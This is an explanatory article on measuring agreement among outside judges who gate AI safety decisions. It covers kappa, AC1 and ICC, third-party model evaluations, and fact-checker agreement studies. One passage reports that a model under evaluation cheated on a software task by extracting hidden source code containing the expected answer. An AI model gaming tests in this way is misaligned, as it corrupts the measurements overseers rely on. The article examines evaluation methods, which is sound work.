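# How reliable are outside human judges as a gate for AI safety decisions?

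## What a judgment gate is and how agreement between judges is measured

AI developers leave some safety decisions to people outside the team that built the system. A *gate* is a point where a judgment decides whether something goes ahead, such as whether an answer reaches a user, a label enters a training set, or a new model is released. An *outside judge*, or third party, is a person or body that makes this judgment and isn't part of the team whose work is being judged. Other fields have used such gates for much longer. Researchers have known since the 1940s that radiologists often read the same image differently, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025). Most of the tools for measuring such differences come from medicine and psychology, and AI researchers have adopted them largely unchanged.

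### Two gates

The smallest gate in AI development is a single comparison. A paid rater reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then picks the better one using written guidelines. The rater usually does not know which version of the model wrote which answer. The choice becomes one training label among many thousands. Developers call these labels human feedback and commonly use them to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict what raters prefer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, note that the method records preference along only one dimension, so a rater who finds one answer safer and the other more useful has to combine both opinions into one choice. Nobody at the company normally reconsiders each case, so the rater's choice stands, though any single choice has very little effect.

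A release evaluation is nearly the reverse, because the evaluator gives a great deal of attention to a single verdict but has no power to stop the release. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary. OpenAI kept the decision to release.

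An advisory verdict can still change a developer's published argument about risk, though that falls short of changing a release. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in its updated review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw beyond the public report: five passages missing from that version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

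The scope of outside evaluation also changed during 2026. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on access, and would also examine training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as further assessors. The public may still learn of outside findings through the developer's own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research.

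### How a gate goes wrong

Both gates can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a dangerous case that the gate lets through, as when the rater prefers an answer with usable instructions for making a poison, or the evaluator reports no serious concern about a model that warrants one. A *false stop* is a harmless case that the gate blocks, as when the rater rewards a refusal to answer an innocent question.

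Anyone who sets up a gate has to trade the two errors against each other. Kraus and Kroll describe a technology company that had to choose between two automatic filters for a question-answering product. The stricter filter risked blocking legitimate questions, and the more lenient one risked letting unsafe questions reach the model. The number of errors of each kind depends on the judges and on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are actually dangerous.

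Counting false passes requires knowing which cases were dangerous, and usually nobody knows. The danger of an answer may depend on who reads it, and the danger of a model may show up months after release or never. People therefore check whether judges agree instead, which requires only a second judge.

### Agreement is not accuracy

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same case agree. It covers both agreement between different judges and one judge's consistency over time. *Validity* is the extent to which judgments match what they are meant to measure. Geijer and colleagues point out that assessing validity requires an external criterion, which studies of image quality often lack, so researchers can assess only reliability. Most safety judgments about AI also lack such a criterion.

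Judges can agree closely on classifications that few other people would accept. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get high agreement between the people doing the sorting. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker Texas Ranger*. A rule such as "count every fall and every blow" could have produced this result, because it is simple to apply consistently but counts a fall from a trampoline the same as a blow in a fight.

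A safety gate can fail in the same way. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are dangerous, and two judges follow guidelines that cover only half of the dangers. Both flag the same 5 dangerous answers and pass the other 95. They agree on every case, so every agreement statistic that can be calculated is at its maximum of 1, even though half of the dangerous answers have passed. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several judges make together, and comparing the judges with each other will not reveal it.

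METR encountered a different kind of validity problem when it began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A scoring script could be perfectly reliable, counting that run as a success every time, and the score would still be a poor measure of the ability to write software.

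Reliability is still useful to measure because low agreement limits how accurate the judges can be as a group. If two judges contradict each other about the same answer, at least one of them is wrong, provided that the question has a right answer. High agreement, however, does not guarantee that the judges are accurate.

### Noise, strictness and honest difference

Judges disagree for different reasons, which call for different treatment. Some disagreement is random, as when a rater gets tired, skips a line, or reads the same ambiguous instruction differently later in the day. These errors go in both directions, so collecting more judgments tends to cancel them out.

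*Strictness* is a judge's steady tendency to score harsher or milder than others. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, one judge might score three answers 2, 3 and 4, while a stricter judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically, but if the gate blocks everything at 4 or above, the milder judge blocks one answer and the stricter judge blocks two. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of traits such as attractiveness. Someone who wants only the highest- and lowest-rated faces can mostly ignore steady differences between raters, but someone who selects by a fixed score needs absolute agreement, meaning that raters give the same scores. A safety gate with a pass mark selects by a fixed score, so consistent ranking is not enough.

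The two filters in Kraus and Kroll's case differed in strictness. Both classified 7,795 questions that people had written on controversial or value-laden subjects. The strict filter flagged 988 questions that the lenient one passed, while the lenient filter flagged only 23 that the strict one passed. About 98% of the disagreements therefore ran in one direction, whereas random error would have spread them more evenly. These judges were programs, but the same pattern between human judges would also indicate a difference in strictness. Collecting more classifications from the same two filters would not close such a gap, but moving a threshold might close much of it.

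Judges also disagree in ways that nobody should want to remove. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as noise in tasks such as counting a name in a document, where a deviating answer is a mistake. They treat it as signal in tasks such as recognising sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs. If reasonable people differ about whether an answer is harmful, a gate's "false pass" has no precise meaning until somebody decides whose standard of harm applies, which is a policy decision that agreement statistics cannot settle.

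### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement:

percent agreement = (cases with the same verdict from both judges ÷ all cases) × 100

The weakness of percent agreement is that judges would sometimes match even without looking at the cases. Two people who choose at random between two labels agree about half the time. When nearly every case is safe, the figure is much higher, because two judges who say "safe" out of habit will match on almost everything.

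Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes this part out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term depends on how often each judge calls a case unsafe. If one judge calls a share *a* of the cases unsafe and the other a share *b*, then judges with unrelated verdicts would both say "unsafe" in *a* × *b* of the cases and "safe" in (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). Chance agreement is the sum of these two shares. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the judges agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

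Suppose two judges rate the same 100 outputs. They agree that 5 are unsafe and 85 are safe. They disagree on the other 10, and each judge calls a different 5 of those unsafe.

- Observed agreement is (5 + 85) ÷ 100 = 0.90.
- Each judge flags 10 outputs in 100, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

Now the mix of outputs changes, but the number of disagreements doesn't. Both judges say "unsafe" on 45 outputs and "safe" on 45, and they disagree on 10 as before, 5 in each direction. Agreement is still 90%. Each judge now flags half of the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

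### Why rare dangers make kappa fall

Kappa can also be written as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the balanced set, chance would produce 50 disagreements and the judges had 10, so kappa is 0.8. When unsafe outputs are rare, chance would produce only 18, so the same 10 disagreements lower kappa to about 0.44.

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. Suppose two judges each classify 90% of dangerous cases and 90% of harmless cases correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of cases whatever the base rate. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the cases are dangerous, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.07 if one in a hundred is, even though their accuracy is unchanged. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn that kappa values do not compare reliably across studies. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*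 finds that the problem tends to start once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of the cases, and most safety work is far above that level.

Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and the usual remedy is Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two categories is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of cases that the judges flag. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's objection that chance agreement in Cohen's kappa can take any value from 0 to 1, although it should never exceed 0.5. In the example with rare dangers, Gwet's chance term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. In the balanced set, both coefficients are 0.80.

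That correction is sensible for many medical studies, but in a safety gate it can hide disagreement about which outputs are unsafe. In the example with rare dangers, at least one judge flagged 15 outputs, but both judges flagged only 5 of them. When the first judge said "unsafe", the second agreed half of the time. Nearly all the agreement that raises AC1 to 0.88 is about harmless outputs. The problem is clearer in an extreme case where the first judge flags 10 outputs and the second passes everything without reading it.

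| Verdicts on 100 outputs | Both "unsafe" | Split | Both "safe" | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs rare | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Unsafe outputs common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One judge passes everything | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The judge who approves everything gets a slightly higher AC1 than the judge who was trying. The first judge's kappa is zero, which seems to better describe what that judge adds to a gate. The low kappa for rare dangers therefore partly results from the arithmetic and partly reflects how unreliable the flags are. A single coefficient can't separate the two, but the counts can. Publishing the four cells of the table (both unsafe, each kind of split, both safe) lets readers calculate every figure in this section.

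Kraus and Kroll published their counts. They report a kappa of 0.094 for the two filters and describe the agreement as low. The same counts give 87% raw agreement and, by Gwet's formula, an AC1 of 0.85. All three agreement measures are correct, but anyone choosing between the filters has more need to know that the lenient one flagged 87 questions and the strict one flagged 1,052.

### More judges and finer scales

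Cohen's kappa handles two judges and a set of categories. Real gates often have more of both.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of judges, provided each case gets the same number of ratings. It calculates chance agreement from all the judges' pooled verdicts, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own rate of flagging. A difference in strictness between judges therefore lowers Fleiss's kappa more than Cohen's. On the counts for the two filters, the pooled method gives 0.04 and Cohen's gives 0.09. Fleiss's kappa also ignores the order of the categories, so a disagreement between "mildly harmful" and "moderately harmful" counts as much as one between "harmless" and "extremely harmful".

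Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, tolerates missing ratings, and on ordered scales can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kraus and Kroll used it because each of the 80 people they asked saw only ten of their 50 questions. Alpha was 0.21, which is not surprising because the filters had disagreed on every question. Geijer and colleagues note that alpha does not distinguish steady bias from random error. This matters for gates because a low value does not show whether the judges are careless or merely differ in strictness.

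Rare categories cause problems for these measures too. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* says that the kappa paradox affects all measures built like kappa, and advises checking its own measure separately for each category. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) shows the effect clearly. Trained annotators rated answers to hostile prompts on a five-point scale of harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, they gave exactly the same rating 71% of the time, but alpha was 0.36 while Gwet's AC2, the version of his coefficient for ordered scales, was 0.96. For GPT-4o, exact agreement was 79% and the two coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.95.

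The share of harmless ratings does not explain the contrast, since it was about 81% for both models. Ford and colleagues point to the pattern of disagreement, in which annotators of Claude's answers mostly differed by one step and very rarely by much more. GPT-4o also drew about twice as many ratings in the top two categories of harm (9.4% against 4.5%). This probably explains part of the contrast, because one-step disagreements lower alpha less when there is more real difference between the answers. Reading only AC2 would therefore suggest that the annotators were almost unanimous about Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reading only alpha would raise doubts about whether they could rate it at all.

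For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the judges. It has several versions. According to Geijer and colleagues, the choice depends on whether the same judges score every case, whether they represent a larger pool of possible judges, whether the study needs consistent ranking or absolute agreement, and whether the gate will rely on one judge's score or the average of several.

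The last question makes a big difference to the result. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons rate 90 chatbot answers for patients recovering from back surgery. For patient safety, the ICC was 0.25 for a single surgeon and 0.49 for the average of the three. Neither is high, perhaps partly because most answers scored close to the maximum and so differed little, which also depresses kappa. *Better Together*, a study of quality standards for US intelligence reports, bases the choice of figure on how people will use the ratings in practice. The averaged ICC is always higher, so a company that tests its procedure with three reviewers and then runs it with one should quote the single-reviewer figure.

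### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Because the coefficients are hard to interpret, authors often translate them into words, usually with Landis and Koch's scale. It labels values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended them to practitioners as a useful guide.

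The same ratings can receive different labels depending on which statistic is used. In the comparison of Cohen's and Gwet's coefficients, which used diagnoses of personality disorder, one pair of raters scored 0.565 by kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 by AC1 ("substantial") on the same data, though Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply these labels to AC1. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, a study in which four reviewers scored medical guidelines, reports a mean ICC of 0.73 for a single reviewer, labeled "substantial", and 0.91 for the average of the four, labeled "almost perfect". In the worked example above, the two judges' agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, and AC1 would also give "almost perfect" for the judge who never read anything.

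Fields also differ in how much disagreement they can tolerate. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in milk teeth, notes that agreement considered good in psychology or sociology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensics. Labels such as "good" don't reflect the consequences of a mistake. A kappa of 0.70 may be enough for sorting customer complaints but far too low for screening answers about nerve agents. To turn a kappa value into a safety standard, someone would first have to set a limit on how many dangerous cases the gate may let through, and then show that the judges stay within it on cases whose danger is already known.

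## How far professional fact-checkers agree

Political fact-checking offers a rare chance to test outside judges, because several organisations publish verdicts on the same politicians. The best known in the United States are PolitiFact, the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, FactCheck.org and Snopes, which started in 1994 and also covers internet rumours. Their staff are trained, have no part in the campaigns they assess, and follow published methods. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* describes how three of the four select topics, research them and reach verdicts. Many fact-checkers have also signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Signatories must pass a yearly assessment of their non-partisanship and their openness about sources, funding and methods, according to *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023).

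Facebook has used these verdicts as a gate. In a programme that began in December 2016, fact-checkers reviewed viral posts and Facebook limited the reach of those they debunked, as Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported. Only IFCN signatories could take part. Meta, Facebook's owner, ended the programme in the United States in early 2025, according to Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026). Such a programme can let a false story keep spreading (a false pass) or cause an accurate story to lose readers (a false stop).

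Professional fact-checkers agree little on which claims to check and moderately on where to place a claim on a scale of truthfulness. They agree almost completely on whether a claim is basically true or false, at least for specific claims on which more than one organisation has published a verdict.

### Choosing claims

Fact-checking organisations have reasonable but different policies for choosing claims, which lead them to check different cases. PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading, whether it matters, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Snopes mainly checks what its readers want to know about. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and typically stops checking when a claim appears to be true. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine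 and colleagues, 2023) describes these policies before comparing the results.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker and reported that both had checked only one in ten statements. The overview *Fact checking* gives the underlying counts, which are 1,178 checks by PolitiFact, 325 by the *Post*, and 77 statements in common. The size of the overlap depends on the denominator:

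- 77 of PolitiFact's 1,178 checks is 6.5%.
- 77 of the *Post*'s 325 checks is 24%.
- 77 of the 1,426 different statements that at least one of them checked is 5.4%.
- 154 of all 1,503 checks, counting both checks of each shared statement, is 10%.

"One in ten" therefore seems to be the last of these. The first two are more useful to anyone who wants a second opinion. PolitiFact had also rated about a quarter of the statements the *Post* checked, while the *Post* had rated about one in fifteen of those PolitiFact checked. Much of that difference arises because the *Post* published fewer checks. Even if every one had matched a PolitiFact check, the overlap would have been only 28% of PolitiFact's total.

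Lim matched statements by hand. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used Lim's pairs to tune an automatic method that compares the wording of claims. They applied it to everything Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. They found a PolitiFact match for 749 of 11,639 Snopes checks (6.4%) and a Snopes match for 722 of 10,710 PolitiFact checks (6.7%).

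Overlap was much higher, at 77.4%, in a study by Markowitz and colleagues, because the *Post* had tried to evaluate all of Donald Trump's public claims during his presidency. Its database of false or misleading claims grew to 30,573 entries. The researchers took 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse and found 397 of them in that database. Those 397 statements make up only about 1.3% of the *Post*'s entries.

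The same researchers also randomly selected 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump and looked for checks of the same claims by FactCheck.org and Snopes. FactCheck.org had checked 21 of the claims, and Snopes had checked 8 of those 21. Neither organisation had checked the other 79.

A much larger collection of fact-checks also shows little overlap. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,112 English-language checks from 39 organisations that had signed the IFCN's code or its European counterpart. These covered 113,762 different claims, of which only 2,977 (2.6%) had been checked by more than one organisation. The true share is probably higher. The matching software accepted only very similar wording, so it will have missed pairs that express one claim in different words, and the researchers could not collect checks from Reuters, the *Washington Post* or Deutsche Welle. The paper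 also cites a study of 95 languages in which 10.26% of claims had more than one check. By either figure, roughly nine in ten claims or more were checked by only one organisation, so agreement on them cannot be measured.

### The missing "true" verdicts

Fact-checkers publish few verdicts of "true". Lee and colleagues found that "true" and "mostly true" made up 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 28.65% of Snopes's. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compares these shares with verdicts from Grok, X's AI assistant, on posts that users had asked it to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Posts on X differ from the political claims that PolitiFact checks. Grok also makes mistakes, but the share was similar, at 50.2%, when Wack and Warren used another AI system's judgments on a sample as the reference. People seem to doubt accurate statements about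 as often as inaccurate ones, while fact-checkers write mostly about inaccurate ones.

Dropping claims that seem true is sensible for journalists with limited time, but it distorts the record of agreement. If FactCheck.org looks into a claim, decides that it is probably true and drops it, while PolitiFact rates the same claim "false", the two organisations disagree. But only one verdict is published, so a comparison of published verdicts misses the disagreement. Agreement among published verdicts therefore probably overstates how far fact-checkers agree about all the claims they look into.

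### Placing a claim on the scale

PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter has six ratings: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire", which is for false claims that are also ridiculous. The *Washington Post*'s scale runs from one Pinocchio, for shading the facts, to four, for what it calls whoppers. Poynter (2017) described rating claims as an editorial method rather than a scientific one, and warned that editors' standards may shift gradually.

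In Lim's study, the two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 shared statements (64%) and close ratings to another 22, so 92% were the same or close. They agreed well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements rated "half true" or "mostly false". Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.52 in the 2017 draft, as quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), and 0.47 in the published article, according to the commentary site The Washington Stand. If the published kappa covers the same 77 ratings, chance alone would have produced matches on about 31% of the statements.

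Markowitz and colleagues compared 109 Trump statements rated by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*, and found a correlation of 0.45 between the ratings. Nearly all the statements PolitiFact rated "pants on fire" also received high Pinocchio counts from the *Post*, but the counts for "half true" statements looked almost random. Most discrepancies were a single step, and only six were two steps. One of the larger discrepancies concerned Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it half true because Trump had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after plans for a golf course there failed. The two organisations seem to have known the same facts but disagreed about how much credit to give a claim for a small true element.

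The correlation of 0.45 somewhat understates how similar the two scales are. The *Post*'s database included only statements with two to four Pinocchios, and the comparison left out statements PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true". Excluding the more accurate statements removes the cases that are easiest to rank consistently, which lowers the correlation, much as kappa falls when the statements being rated differ little in accuracy.

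### What lies behind the mismatches

Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matched claims, or 69.6%. Altuncu and colleagues later misreported the mismatch rate as 6.5%, which is roughly the share of checks that had a match at all. The correct figure is 228 of 749, or 30.4%. Lee and colleagues read all 228 mismatches and sorted them by cause:

- In 98 cases the scales differed. Snopes uses labels such as "miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire" that PolitiFact lacks.
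- In 59 cases the two organisations focused on different parts of a claim. Snopes rated a story that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "false", because salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "mostly false", because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.
- In 57 cases the claims only resembled each other. The software had paired a statement that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 with a statement that only one person did.
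- In 13 cases Snopes had called a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact had called it "false". Snopes published its check of a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine three days before PolitiFact did.
- In one case the verdicts contradicted each other. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written in 2014 that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated a claim about Carson's position "mostly true", while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it "mostly false".

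Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, with one real conflict in 749 cases after adjustments. The 57 pairs in which the claims differed clearly don't belong in the comparison, and without them the ratings match in 521 of 692 cases, or 75%. The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss, because deciding which part of a claim matters most is a large part of a fact-checker's job.

The researchers also examined only the mismatches by hand, not the 521 matches. The software presumably paired different claims in some of those matches too. Most verdicts at both organisations are "false", so many such pairs would have received the same rating by coincidence.

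Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided most of these complications by having three professional fact-checkers each research the same 207 news articles and choose from the same four verdicts (true, misleading, false and can't tell). Facebook's algorithms had flagged the articles for checking. All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa, the version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.38.

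Converting these figures into agreement between pairs makes them comparable with the others. Three judges form three pairs. All three pairs match when the judges are unanimous, and one pair matches when only two judges agree. The average pair therefore matched on 49.3% + (42.0% ÷ 3) = 63.3% of articles.

That is slightly below the rate for Snopes and PolitiFact, even though the three fact-checkers used the same scale and rated the same articles. The cases may have been harder, because the algorithms looked for doubtful content and an article can contain many claims. The three also worked alone, whereas fact-checking organisations usually work in teams. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute nearly all of the mismatches in Lee and colleagues' data to technicalities. Allen and colleagues also had the fact-checkers score accuracy on a finer scale. The average correlation between their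 scores was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

Other comparisons give similar figures. Altuncu and colleagues cite a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election, in which the organisations agreed on the verdict in 97 of 142 overlapping checks. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that professional fact-checkers agreed 64.0% of the time on 100 posts from X. Wack and Warren cite 59.3% agreement on 188 posts, apparently from a later version of the same work.

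| Comparison | Cases | Same rating | A looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the *Post* (Lim) | 77 | 64% | 92% same or close |
| Snopes and PolitiFact (Lee and colleagues) | 749 | 70% | 74% after merging categories |
| Three hired fact-checkers (Allen and colleagues) | 207 | 63% per pair | 91% with at least two alike |
| Five Brazilian organisations (cited by Altuncu and colleagues) | 142 | 68% | |
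| Hired fact-checkers on posts from X (cited by Wack and Warren) | 188 | 59% | |

The studies differ in country, period, scale and method, yet exact agreement stays between 59% and 70%. Published conclusions about whether fact-checkers agree often depend on which of the last two columns the writer quotes.

### True or false

Markowitz and colleagues report almost complete agreement among fact-checkers on whether a statement was true or false. Snopes or FactCheck.org had checked only 21 of the 100 randomly chosen statements, but reached the same basic conclusion as PolitiFact on all 21.

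The 397 statements that PolitiFact and the *Post* had in common cannot show whether the two ever reached opposite verdicts, because the researchers selected statements that PolitiFact considered at least partly false and looked for them in the *Post*'s list of false or misleading statements. A more informative test used 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and only one of them appeared in the *Post*'s list. If the *Post* had considered all 64 misleading and recorded them at its usual rate of 77%, about 50 would have been there. The researchers searched for these 64 only by exact wording, so they may have missed a few, but probably not dozens.

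The four researchers also checked ten of the statements themselves, without consulting any published fact-check. They agreed unanimously on eight. On the other two, three reached a verdict and the fourth considered the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false. They took this as confirmation of the published verdicts. Few studies in this literature compare fact-checkers with anything other than each other, but ten statements are too few to estimate an error rate.

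Broad political questions produce less agreement. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared how three fact-checking organisations had treated three disputed subjects: whether climate change is real, how much racism affects people's lives, and what the national debt will lead to. It found substantial differences both in the questions the organisations asked and in their answers. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, the fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism.

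### Why a pass mark changes the result

The simplest way to raise agreement is to use fewer categories. Wack and Warren's study provides an example, although its two coders were classifying Grok's answers rather than checking facts. They sorted 100 answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and agreed on 84, for a kappa of 0.76. On the 72 answers that both coded as either true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, and kappa was 0.97. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether an answer counted as mixed.

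Merging categories raised agreement less for Snopes and PolitiFact. When Lee and colleagues combined "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", agreement rose from 69.6% to 74.2%. This resolved 35 of the 228 mismatches. The other 193 included pairs in which one organisation had used a middle rating or a special label, which belongs to neither merged group.

Researchers can merge categories or set mixed cases aside, but a gate has to pass or block every case it receives. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, two fact-checkers agree on 60 clear cases. They both rate each of the other 40 either "half true" or "mostly false", but choose the same rating for only 20 of them. Their exact agreement is therefore 80%. Merging the two middle ratings into "mixed" raises it to 100%, even though neither fact-checker has changed their opinion of any claim.

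If a platform blocks everything rated "mostly false" or worse, the outcome for 20 of the 100 claims depends on which fact-checker receives them. Renaming all 40 middle cases "mixed" doesn't help, because the platform still has to decide whether to block them. If it blocked only claims rated "pants on fire", the same two fact-checkers might almost never produce different outcomes, but many false claims would get through.

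Whether a disagreement changes the outcome depends on where the pass mark is. The two ratings of the congressional pay story, "false" and "mostly false", lead to the same outcome under most rules. The two ratings of the claim about Trump's environmental awards lead to opposite outcomes under any rule that blocks whoppers and passes half-truths, although both organisations agreed that the claim was exaggerated. The outcome also depends on timing. Lee and colleagues could treat "unproven" and "false" as compatible because PolitiFact published three days after Snopes, which might well have reached the same verdict by then. A platform deciding on the first day whether to limit a post would have had only "unproven" to go on.

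### Does agreement show that fact-checkers are right?

Some critics doubt that anyone can rate political claims in this way. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. In their view, these practices assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. The pay-raise story illustrates the first objection. Salaries had stayed the same but office budgets had risen, so a single rating had to combine two answers.

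Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that some of Uscinski and Butler's examples came from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also pointed to how consistently the established fact-checkers agree, and defended their role mainly in cases of unambiguous deception. Amazeen's evidence came from political advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports that when FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Post* checked the same advertising claims in those campaigns (53 in 2008 and 97 in 2012), they reached similar conclusions on 95% to 100% of them, depending on the year and the combination of organisations.

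In a rejoinder to Amazeen, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that agreement between fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, because it could come from shared political biases as easily as from access to the truth. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims that nobody can verify, such as predictions, or that remain open to dispute, such as claims about the causes of economic events. *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) repeats the argument about shared bias and adds that fact-checkers often disagree.

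Uscinski's logic is sound, because agreement statistics cannot reveal a shared error. Fact-checkers are also not fully independent of each other. PolitiFact's article on the DMX rumour cited an earlier one by Snopes, and a fact-checker who has read another's verdict may be inclined to repeat it.

However, fact-checkers' agreement seems better explained by clear evidence than by a shared political leaning. Lim found that they agreed most on blatant falsehoods and least in the ambiguous middle of the scale, as did Markowitz and colleagues. A shared leaning should matter most in that middle, where the facts constrain a judge least. If it were the main cause of agreement, fact-checkers would tend to push ambiguous statements in the same direction and agree about them fairly well. They could still be biased in which claims they choose to check, which comparing their verdicts can't reveal.

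Much of the remaining conflict between the studies probably arises because they cover different kinds of claim. Campaign advertisements often make specific assertions about a record, such as how somebody voted, and an official document can settle many of them. Claims about the consequences of the national debt depend on economic theory and forecasting, and Uscinski considers such claims unsuitable for a verdict. Amazeen can therefore be right about the advertisements and Marietta and colleagues about the debt. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), based on observation of fact-checkers at work, defends the possibility of objective practice more generally by describing the methods they use to settle political claims.

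### From political claims to AI safety

Some of these findings probably apply to outside judgments about AI, most clearly those about the choice of cases. An evaluator with a few weeks and limited access has to choose which dangers to look for, much as PolitiFact has to choose among a president's statements, and two evaluators who choose different dangers don't check each other's findings. Allen and colleagues also describe an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some stories assume that somebody has verified the stories without a warning. Readers of an outside evaluation could similarly assume that somebody has checked for dangers that nobody tested.

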